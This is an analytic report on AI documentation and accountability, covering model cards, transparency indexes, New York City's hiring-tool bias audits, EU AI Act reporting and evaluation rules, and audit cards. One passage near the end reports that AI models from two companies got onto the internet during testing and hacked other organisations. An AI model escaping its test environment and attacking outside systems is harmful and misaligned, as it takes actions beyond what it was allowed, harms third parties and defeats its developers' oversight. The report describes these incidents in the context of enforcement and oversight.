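The cards also leave out much that ethics guidelines ask for. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew 43 requirements from 26 guidelines and three documentation forms, and looked for them in ten cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face. All ten explained the quality of the data, the training or the results, but none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate after release, which ten of the guidelines call for. Puhlfürß and colleagues partly blame the original form, where ethics comes near the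 end under a vague heading.

### Whether a fuller card changes anything

All these studies concern whether developers report an item. Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing whether the report improves anyone's decisions. They took 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-authored the paper wrote a detailed card for each, which took 40 minutes on average and produced about 600 words. They compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards with those of 92 similar models that kept their poor cards or had none.

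The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Averaged over all 42 models, the increase was about 12%, and nearly all of it came from the second batch.

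Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because the holiday, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both uploads. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since there were few models and downloads include automatic retrievals by software that doesn't use the card.

Even if the 29% figure is reliable, it would show only that more people chose the model, not that they chose well. The experiment also didn't test whether model cards improve evaluations, since the new cards described the same models and the same tests.

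Larger studies of popularity can't settle the question. Wu and colleagues compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular 80% and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples. But well-staffed laboratories probably both write longer cards and build models that people want. Among the 500 most downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between downloads and how much a card covers safety and governance.

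The experiment in Winecoff and Bogen's review comes closest to testing whether datasheets have an effect. Documentation helped readers notice problems but did not help them plan what to do next, so the experiment supports using datasheets as reminders more than it supports the idea that they lead to better systems.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers write their own model cards, and no outsider has to check them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an outside checklist for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Its researchers, mostly at US universities, score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses how much hardware it used to train its main model. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was meant to encourage companies to share more and to track whether they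 did.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public information that the researchers collected | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own search for six | 41 | 95 |

In 2023 the companies could only dispute their scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked 19 developers to report on the same 100 indicators, and 14 did. Their reports were made public, so a company could gain a point by answering a question for the first time. Companies gave new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise in scores. This is direct evidence that an outside checklist can change what companies report. Some of the new answers involved no change beyond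 the reporting itself, such as when companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data.

The fall in 2025 has several causes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored four companies that were not in the 2024 edition: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Midjourney and xAI got 14 points each. The nine companies from the 2024 edition averaged about 49, based on the paper's group averages, so the newcomers account for nearly half of the drop in the average from 58.

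The returning companies also did worse. Mistral fell by 37 points and Anthropic by 5 after submitting reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Missing reports can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted reports both times and still fell by about 13 points on average. The researchers had also rewritten the indicators, adding detailed questions about where training data comes from and how people use the models. Separating the effect of harder questions from that of greater secrecy would require scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators. At least some of the decline reflects less disclosure, since AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

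The same company can score very differently on different checklists. In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues published scores for 50 models on their own list, which gives 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and severe risks. xAI was among the best on that list, at around 80%, but joint last on the Index, which covers training data, computing power and economic impact in much more detail. Readers therefore need to know what a checklist contains to interpret a completeness score.

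The Index measures reporting, but its findings also bear on whether anyone could check the evaluations. Most companies disclosed tests of capabilities and risks, often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The question about unseen applications on the CV tool's checklist covers the same issue. Without an answer, a high score could mean that the model had seen the test questions before.

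### What people who reuse a model need

Many people who download a model adapt it and release the result. Chae and colleagues argued in August 2026 that current cards fail these users. They examined the 500 most downloaded models as of January 2026. All but two had a card, and a keyword search found some safety information for 75%, but only 21% had an acceptable use policy.

They also argue that cards often warn a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test, so a reader can't tell when the safeguards fail. Developers also seldom disclose which other models they used to build theirs, for example to generate training data. If the CV vendor built its tool on such a model and found that the tool gave lower scores to CVs with certain names, it couldn't trace the bias to its source.

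Chae and colleagues also point out that a card only provides information, and can't forbid anything or assign responsibility. Usage policies could do both, but 61% of the 500 models came with permissive open-source licences, which they think leave no legal room to restrict use. They propose a safety card that records a model's ancestry and the conditions of its safety tests, together with standard usage policies and new licences that make the policies binding. They give good evidence that the information is missing, but less that people would use it.

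Discussions on Hugging Face suggest that people who reuse models mostly want information about things other than safety. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) labelled the topics in 662 discussion threads about 38 models in *When Models Meet Users*. Access and licensing came up 137 times, getting the model to run 121 times, and documentation and tutorials 72 times. Bias and content moderation came up four times, though the study excluded models whose discussions were mostly political. These counts may understate the importance of such risks, because job applicants rejected by a model are unlikely to post on developer forums, and developers are unlikely to ask about a risk that nobody has mentioned. A safety card might therefore help auditors more than the developers it is meant for.

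### Cards drafted by language models

One answer to thin and missing cards is to have a language model write them. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) proposed this, and in August 2026 Toma, Grewal and Bezemer tested it in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They chose 48 popular models with long cards, removed the cards, and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any associated research paper. They told it to fill in a template based on Mitchell's, cite a source for everything, and write "Insufficient information" where it found nothing.

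A panel of language models judged 26 of the 48 drafts (54%) entirely correct. Most of the others had one wrong subsection, typically with a number that did not match the cited file. This is a lenient test of the second link, whether the report is true, because the panel compared each draft only with the files it cited, and one of the two main judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written the drafts.

The study's counts of empty subsections allow a rough test of whether the drafts, even when correct, added anything. The template has 32 subsections, which makes 1,536 across the 48 models. The human authors left 512 of them empty and the language model left 530, so the drafts were no fuller overall, but the gaps were in different places. The number of models with nothing on how the developers prepared the training data fell from 20 to 7, because the language model found the answer in the paper or the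 files and put it where a reader would look for it. But the number with no caveats rose from 3 to 12, and the number with no named training dataset rose from 3 to 17, so the drafts lost some information that only the developers had thought to mention.

A draft also can't include results from a test that nobody ran. Results for combinations of groups, which Mitchell and colleagues had emphasized, were missing from 44 of the 48 human-written cards and from 41 of the drafts. A language model may also fill such gaps with plausible prose. When Toma and colleagues asked one only to rearrange existing cards under standard headings, it added unsupported material on ethics to 15 of the 48. In ten cards it copied the template's instructions into the ethics section.

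Automation works better when the software has measured something. In the 2022 data, 85% of the few sections on environmental impact came from model-building tools that tracked carbon emissions and wrote the result into the card. Those entries contained facts the developer might never have collected by hand.

Drafting may work worst for the models that need it most, those without a research paper, which are the least likely to document their limitations. When Toma and colleagues removed the paper for the 26 models that had one, 23 of the drafts had no information on which data the developers had used for testing. Only 13.5% of the records that Erfan and colleagues generated referred to a paper.

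## New York City's required bias audit summary

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool, such as one that screens CVs, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The summary must include specific information, whereas developers on Hugging Face can leave most of a model card blank. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law to create a system of third-party audits for AI, according to *Auditing Work* by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024).

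### What the employer must publish

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what an employer must post in the employment section of its website:

- the date of the latest audit and the date the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of people the tool assessed whose sex or race is unknown
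- for each group, the number of applicants, the selection rate or scoring rate, and the impact ratio

The summary covers two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and their 14 combinations, so a complete summary has 23 rows. If the auditor uses test data instead of real applications, the summary must explain why and describe how the data was produced. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

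The rule defines three figures:

- Selection rate = people in the group whom the tool selects ÷ people in the group who applied
- Scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of all applicants ÷ people in the group
- Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

Auditors use the selection rate for tools that decide who moves forward and the scoring rate for tools that only give scores. Suppose the CV tool forwards 100 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women to a recruiter.

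| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 100 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.80 |

The ratio of 0.80 is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.40 can keep using it after publishing the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

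The ratio of 0.80 is also imprecise. If one fewer woman had been selected, it would be 0.79, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 1.06. Unlike the model card that Mitchell and colleagues designed, the city's summary doesn't include uncertainty.

### Different figures from a correct form

The rule allows several employers to pool their data, which helps small firms with too few applicants for a meaningful test. Suppose the employer in the table pools its data with employer B, where the same tool selects 100 of 400 men and 90 of 300 women. Together they selected 200 of 800 men and 150 of 600 women, or 25% of each. Both can therefore publish a ratio of 1.00, even though women at the original employer are a fifth less likely than men to be selected.

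Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither company. If one employer selects half of its 400 men and half of its 100 women, and another selects a tenth of its 100 men and a tenth of its 400 women, each has a ratio of 1.00. The pooled rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.43. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it has contributed its own data, but the rule sets no minimum share. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, confirms that the companies don't have to be hiring for the same type of job.

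An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's sample table, only one of the 23 ratios is below 0.8, the 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. They are under 1% of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could drop that ratio and every remaining one would be above 0.8. The exemption makes sense for a group this small, since selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But the threshold is a percentage, so an auditor with 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable ratio. The summary must still give the size and rate of an excluded group, so a determined reader could calculate the missing ratio.

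Small groups that aren't excluded can distort every other group's ratio, because the group with the highest rate becomes the benchmark. In another of the department's sample tables, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them for the top rate. They are 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor can't exclude them. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, every other group's ratio would have dropped by about a quarter. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that choosing the reference group after seeing the data makes the test statistically invalid.

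The scoring rate has a different problem because recruiters rarely interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 104 men and 96 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92, which suggests little disparity. Now suppose recruiters interview only the 40 people with the highest scores, and 30 of them are men. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the employer would still publish 0.92.

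The summary must include the number of applicants who didn't give their sex or race, but it doesn't have to include how many of them the tool selected. Readers therefore can't calculate how these applicants would affect the ratios. Suppose another 100 people applied through the tool in the table without stating their sex, and it selected 15 of them. If all 100 were women, the true ratio would be 0.75, not 0.80. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that many tools that appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule might violate it once such applicants are counted.

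The department forbids auditors from filling this gap by guessing. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that some do it anyway, often by inferring sex and ethnicity from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the country's population is, which would produce a table that looked complete but was worthless.

### How many employers publish a summary

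For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 for bias audit reports and notices, as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers checked what they found. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about retail or restaurant jobs. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send by email.

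Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, though the law may not apply to much of that software.

The 5% can't be read as a compliance rate because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. An employer that gives the CV tool's score 40% of the weight, and experience and qualifications 30% each, is covered. An employer with the same tool that gives the score 30% and the others 35% each can decide that it is not, and applicants can't see the weights. Compliance was 100% if only 18 of the 391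 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether anyone has broken the law.

Employers use this freedom. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. They found that civil society groups often wanted the department to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the condition, and the department did.

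The published reports were suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 reports, and only nine of the ratios were below 0.8. Employers had also used the 2% exemption to leave out 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, if not most, have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. The published ratios are clearly a poor guide to the tools in use, although the audited tools may be fair and none of this proves that employers hide bad results.

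### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, and three quarters of the test calls that auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

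The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. An investigation might not confirm all of them, but the department's count of one isn't very credible either, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Dutch audits lacked this kind of test, in which two sets of officials check the same documents against the same rule.

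The 32 companies came from the lists compiled by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had published something. The review of their audits therefore provides no evidence about employers that didn't publish anything, which are probably the larger problem.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the yearly audits and consult the technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Applicants usually can't tell when an employer has used a covered tool, so relying on complaints is a poor way to find violations, and the shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers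 comply.

Enforcement may get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, its plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and its new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases. In the autumn of 2026 the department warned companies against using algorithms in ways that harm workers. However, the large cases WilmerHale describes concern workers' pay, and the city's main AI proposals that autumn, on customer-service chatbots and personalised prices, would not change the audit formulas.

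### Why employers hold back

Employers reasonably complain that the law requires them to publish evidence that others can use against them. A ratio below 0.8 could prompt a lawsuit, and a higher ratio doesn't rule one out. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more, so a lawyer might well advise a client not to publish. Federal agencies have been less of a threat since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. But in December 2025 New York State wrote into law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect alone, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains.

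Employers also depend on vendors, who hold much of the data and have no duties under the law. Several of the 16 auditors and other experts Groves and colleagues studied had trouble getting data from vendors, sometimes because of non-disclosure agreements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results".

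### What the fixed metric achieved and left out

The law produced summaries with the same columns, so Gerchick and colleagues could combine the results of all 116 audits in one dataset. That would be impractical with model cards, in which Mamirov and colleagues found 947 section names. Combining the audits still took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection and employers publish the tables as PDFs, slides or web pages. Some employers posted each new audit at the same address as the old one, which erased the previous year's figures. The results are also not fully comparable, because a ratio in one summary may cover a single company's applicants while the same column in another covers applicants pooled from many companies.

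The law probably also led to some tests that would not otherwise have happened, which no one has shown for model cards. One auditor described clients who had never collected data on sex or ethnicity and thought this made bias impossible. Another said that clients went through something like the stages of grief, first claiming that they must have sent the wrong data, but that the audits left companies with a single document about their AI system. These impressions come from people who sell audits, and there is no comparison with similar companies elsewhere. At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which avoids the audit but may or may not make its hiring fairer.

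The metric doesn't measure how well a tool chooses employees. A program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group. A CV tool that selected men and women at the same rate would also score 1.00 for both, even if it missed many of the qualified women. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so a tool could reject everyone over 50 without the audit showing it. Applicants also aren't told how biased human reviewers are, which they would need to know to decide whether to ask for a human review instead.

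Galdon Clavell, who wrote the European checklist, and González Sendino built software to produce the New York audits automatically. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they describe the problems they had with the data, the range of groups covered and the impact ratio itself, and they hope that other cities will write better laws.

Illinois instead made it a civil rights violation, starting in January 2026, to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Wright and colleagues would keep New York City's audits but require them for every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses it, and have employers file the reports in one place and one format. Employers could then no longer avoid an audit by changing how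 much weight they claim to give the score, and a missing report would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

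## The documentation forms of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers most kinds of AI, whereas New York's law covers one kind of tool and one kind of test. The Act also requires far more documentation, but little of it is public. One set of documentation duties applies to high-risk AI systems, which include tools for hiring, education and law enforcement. Another applies to general-purpose AI models, which is roughly the Act's term for foundation models. Both sets would matter for the CV-screening tool if its vendor built it on another company's general-purpose model.

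### High-risk systems

The vendor of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before putting it on the market. *Annex IV* of the Act lists nine things to cover, from the system's purpose and version to the plan for monitoring it after release. Three parts of the list bear directly on evaluation:

- the test procedures and data, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, and all test logs and reports, which the people responsible must date and sign
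- the system's accuracy overall and for the specific groups of people it will be used on
- an explanation of why the metrics suit the system

A CV-screening vendor that reported 92% agreement with recruiters would have to explain why that agreement is a good sign of who will do the job well. Employers in New York can publish an impact ratio without explaining why it is a suitable measure. The vendor could still give weak reasons, but an inspector could challenge them. The signature also helps because it names a person who would have to answer for a false report.

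However, no vendor has to produce this documentation yet. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply to tools like this one, and postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products has until August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

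| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Documentation of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Documentation of high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### The Model Documentation Form

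Developers of general-purpose models must keep one set of documentation for regulators, under Annex XI of the Act, and a shorter set for companies that build on the model, under Annex XII. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide, written by independent experts, to meeting these duties. Its transparency chapter includes the *Model Documentation Form*, which combines the two sets. Tick boxes beside each entry show who may receive it: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities, or companies building on the model.

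| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, release dates, any model it was adapted from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to run it | No | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters (a measure of model size) | To two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
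| Main steps in training and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

On the form, a developer records the amount and type of test data used, but not the model's results on it. Annex XII also omits test results, so a company choosing between two models can't compare their performance from these documents alone.

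The CV vendor also does not receive some entries that it would need. The entry on bias in the training data goes only to regulators. So does the entry naming any models the developer used to generate artificial training data, although Chae and colleagues found that people who reuse models seldom get this information. The vendor can request more if it knows what to ask for, and developers who follow the Code must normally reply within 14 days with whatever the vendor needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to protection of trade secrets.

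Most of the form stays confidential. Developers give other companies the part meant for them without waiting for a request, but regulators see their part only if the AI Office requests it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require it. A developer could therefore complete the regulators' entries and keep them on file for the required ten years without anyone outside the company reading them. Most developers of free, open-source models don't have to fill in the form, unless the model is among the most advanced.

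### The model report to the AI Office

The most advanced models come with further duties because the Act treats them as posing "systemic risk", which roughly means harm on a very large scale. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four such risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the chapter must give the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model. They can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. The report must include:

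- how they trained the model, how they expect people to use it, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything)
- a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that case would no longer hold
- all relevant evaluation results, with how they ran and scored each test and what elicitation they used
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
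- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not having used any
- the safety and security measures, and the limitations of the safety measures

The AI Office can let a developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer immediately sends its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Developers must update the report when something undermines those reasons, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

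Reading the random samples is a quick way to check the scores. An expert might notice, for example, that the model "failed" a task because the software crashed. But five samples can miss a fault. If a fault spoiled 10% of the attempts, the chance of seeing at least one spoiled attempt among the five is about 41% (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). If it spoiled 30%, the chance is about 83%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, though it would need a reason to suspect a problem.

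### Requirements for the test itself

Model cards, FactSheets and the Model Documentation Form only require developers to describe what they did. Appendix 3 of the safety chapter also sets requirements for the evaluation.

Suppose a developer gives its model 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each and no tools, and the model solves 10. The reporting rules require the developer to describe how it elicited the model's abilities, and it could comply by stating those test conditions. Appendix 3.2 requires the elicitation to at least match what realistic attackers could do. If criminals could give the model hacking software and 20 attempts per task, the developer has to test it in a comparable way, and the model might then solve 60. The original report would have been complete and truthful but would have made the model look much less dangerous than it is.

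Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to meet three criteria, which the Code's glossary defines:

| Criterion | Meaning | One way to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of flaws in method | Keep test questions out of the training data |
| External validity | The results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test | Document how the test setting differs from the real world |
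| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Have an independent team repeat the evaluation |

These match three of the four criteria that Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed for evaluations under the Act. They believed that no standards existed at the time to promote the quality of such tests. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) lists design, implementation, execution and documentation practices that may help developers meet all three.

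The criteria are demanding but imprecise. The Code gives "large enough sample sizes" as an example of how to show internal validity, but doesn't specify a number. One of its few figures is that evaluation teams should usually have at least 20 business days. This vagueness may be justified, since fixed minimums might soon go out of date, but a developer and the AI Office could easily disagree about whether a test was rigorous. The criteria also don't make results comparable. Developers choose their own tests, so two model reports could meet all three criteria without having a single test in common.

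### Who signed, and how the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

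Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine companies for false or incomplete answers. These powers make it easier to check whether a report is true.

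Developers were slow to share information before these powers applied. In March, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an AI Office official as saying that some smaller companies had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant, even about the mandatory summary of training data. The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the training summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Some of these companies may have only older models, which have until August 2027 to comply, but the number suggests that many developers will skip even a compulsory public form when nobody enforces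 it.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had disclosed over the summer that their models had got onto the internet during tests and hacked other organisations. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that the Commission had written to the two companies again on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The forms can't include incidents that the companies haven't noticed.

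The Commission received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

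A model report is due when a model goes on the market, but these incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to models that are still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply inside the test environment, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Companies that have signed the Code, however, must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

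### Whether testing has changed

There is little evidence so far on whether any of these forms has changed how companies test their models. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared the practices of eight developers with the Code's requirements. Its *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers elicitation, and its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers outside evaluators. Both describe practice at a single date, so they can't show that the Code caused it.

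The AI Office is best placed to follow companies over time because it receives successive unredacted reports, and each update includes a log of changes. It could check, for instance, whether a company now makes more attempts per task than it did a year ago. It would also need data on companies that haven't signed, for comparison. Outside researchers would find such a study very difficult because signatories need to publish only a summary of each report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

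### Public reports in the United States

Some US states rely more on publication. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report on their websites when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. The law has no equivalent of the Code's criteria for a rigorous evaluation, so a developer could comply by accurately summarising a weak test.

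Public reports let journalists, rivals and academics look for gaps, which is how the Foundation Model Transparency Index works. But the experience of New York's employers suggests that companies hold back findings that others could use against them in court. A confidential report gives developers less reason to withhold them, and the AI Office can see samples that a company might never publish. But if the office's staff miss a flaw, hardly anyone else could catch it.

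US lawmakers and companies are also considering outside assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. It argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still hard to build. An independent assessor who gave the model in the hacking example one attempt per task and no tools would underestimate the danger as badly as the developer did.

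## Audit cards: reporting who audited and with what access

*Audit Cards*, an April 2025 paper by Leon Staufer, Mick Yang, Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper, proposes a form for reporting who tested an AI system, on what terms and with what access. Suppose two auditors find no bias in the CV-screening tool and report the same impact ratios. One had two days and a set of applications that the vendor picked, while the other had three months, the full logs and permission to question the developers. Without those details, a reader couldn't tell which report deserves more trust. An evaluator can publish an audit card separately or add the same information to a model report. The paper uses "audit" for any formal evaluation of a model, including one that a developer runs on its own product.

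### What goes on the card

The card has six features, and a checklist of about 70 questions goes with them.

| Feature | What the evaluator records | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Expertise and background of the evaluators | Whether any of them has audited hiring software before |
| What | Version, purpose and type of test, and what would make the findings out of date | Version 2.3; findings lapse if the vendor retrains the model |
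| How | Method, and how to interpret the scores | Why agreement with recruiters is a good measure |
| Access | What the evaluators could see, and their time, money and computing power | Two days, with no access to the training data |
| Integrity | How the client chose and paid them, conflicts of interest, limits in the contract | The vendor paid a fixed fee and could block publication |
| Review | Who checked the report, how to send corrections, who gets the results | A second auditor read the draft |

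Three principles apply to every row: evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and describe the limitations of what they found.

Staufer and colleagues first searched for papers on AI audits and evaluations, but found only eight relevant ones. They widened the search to transparency, technical test design and social research on AI, and ended up with 25 papers. They then scored how strongly each paper argued for reporting 24 different items, and merged the items into the audit card. They also interviewed ten experts from companies, nonprofits and governments for about half an hour each, but left two out of the analysis because they spoke off the record.

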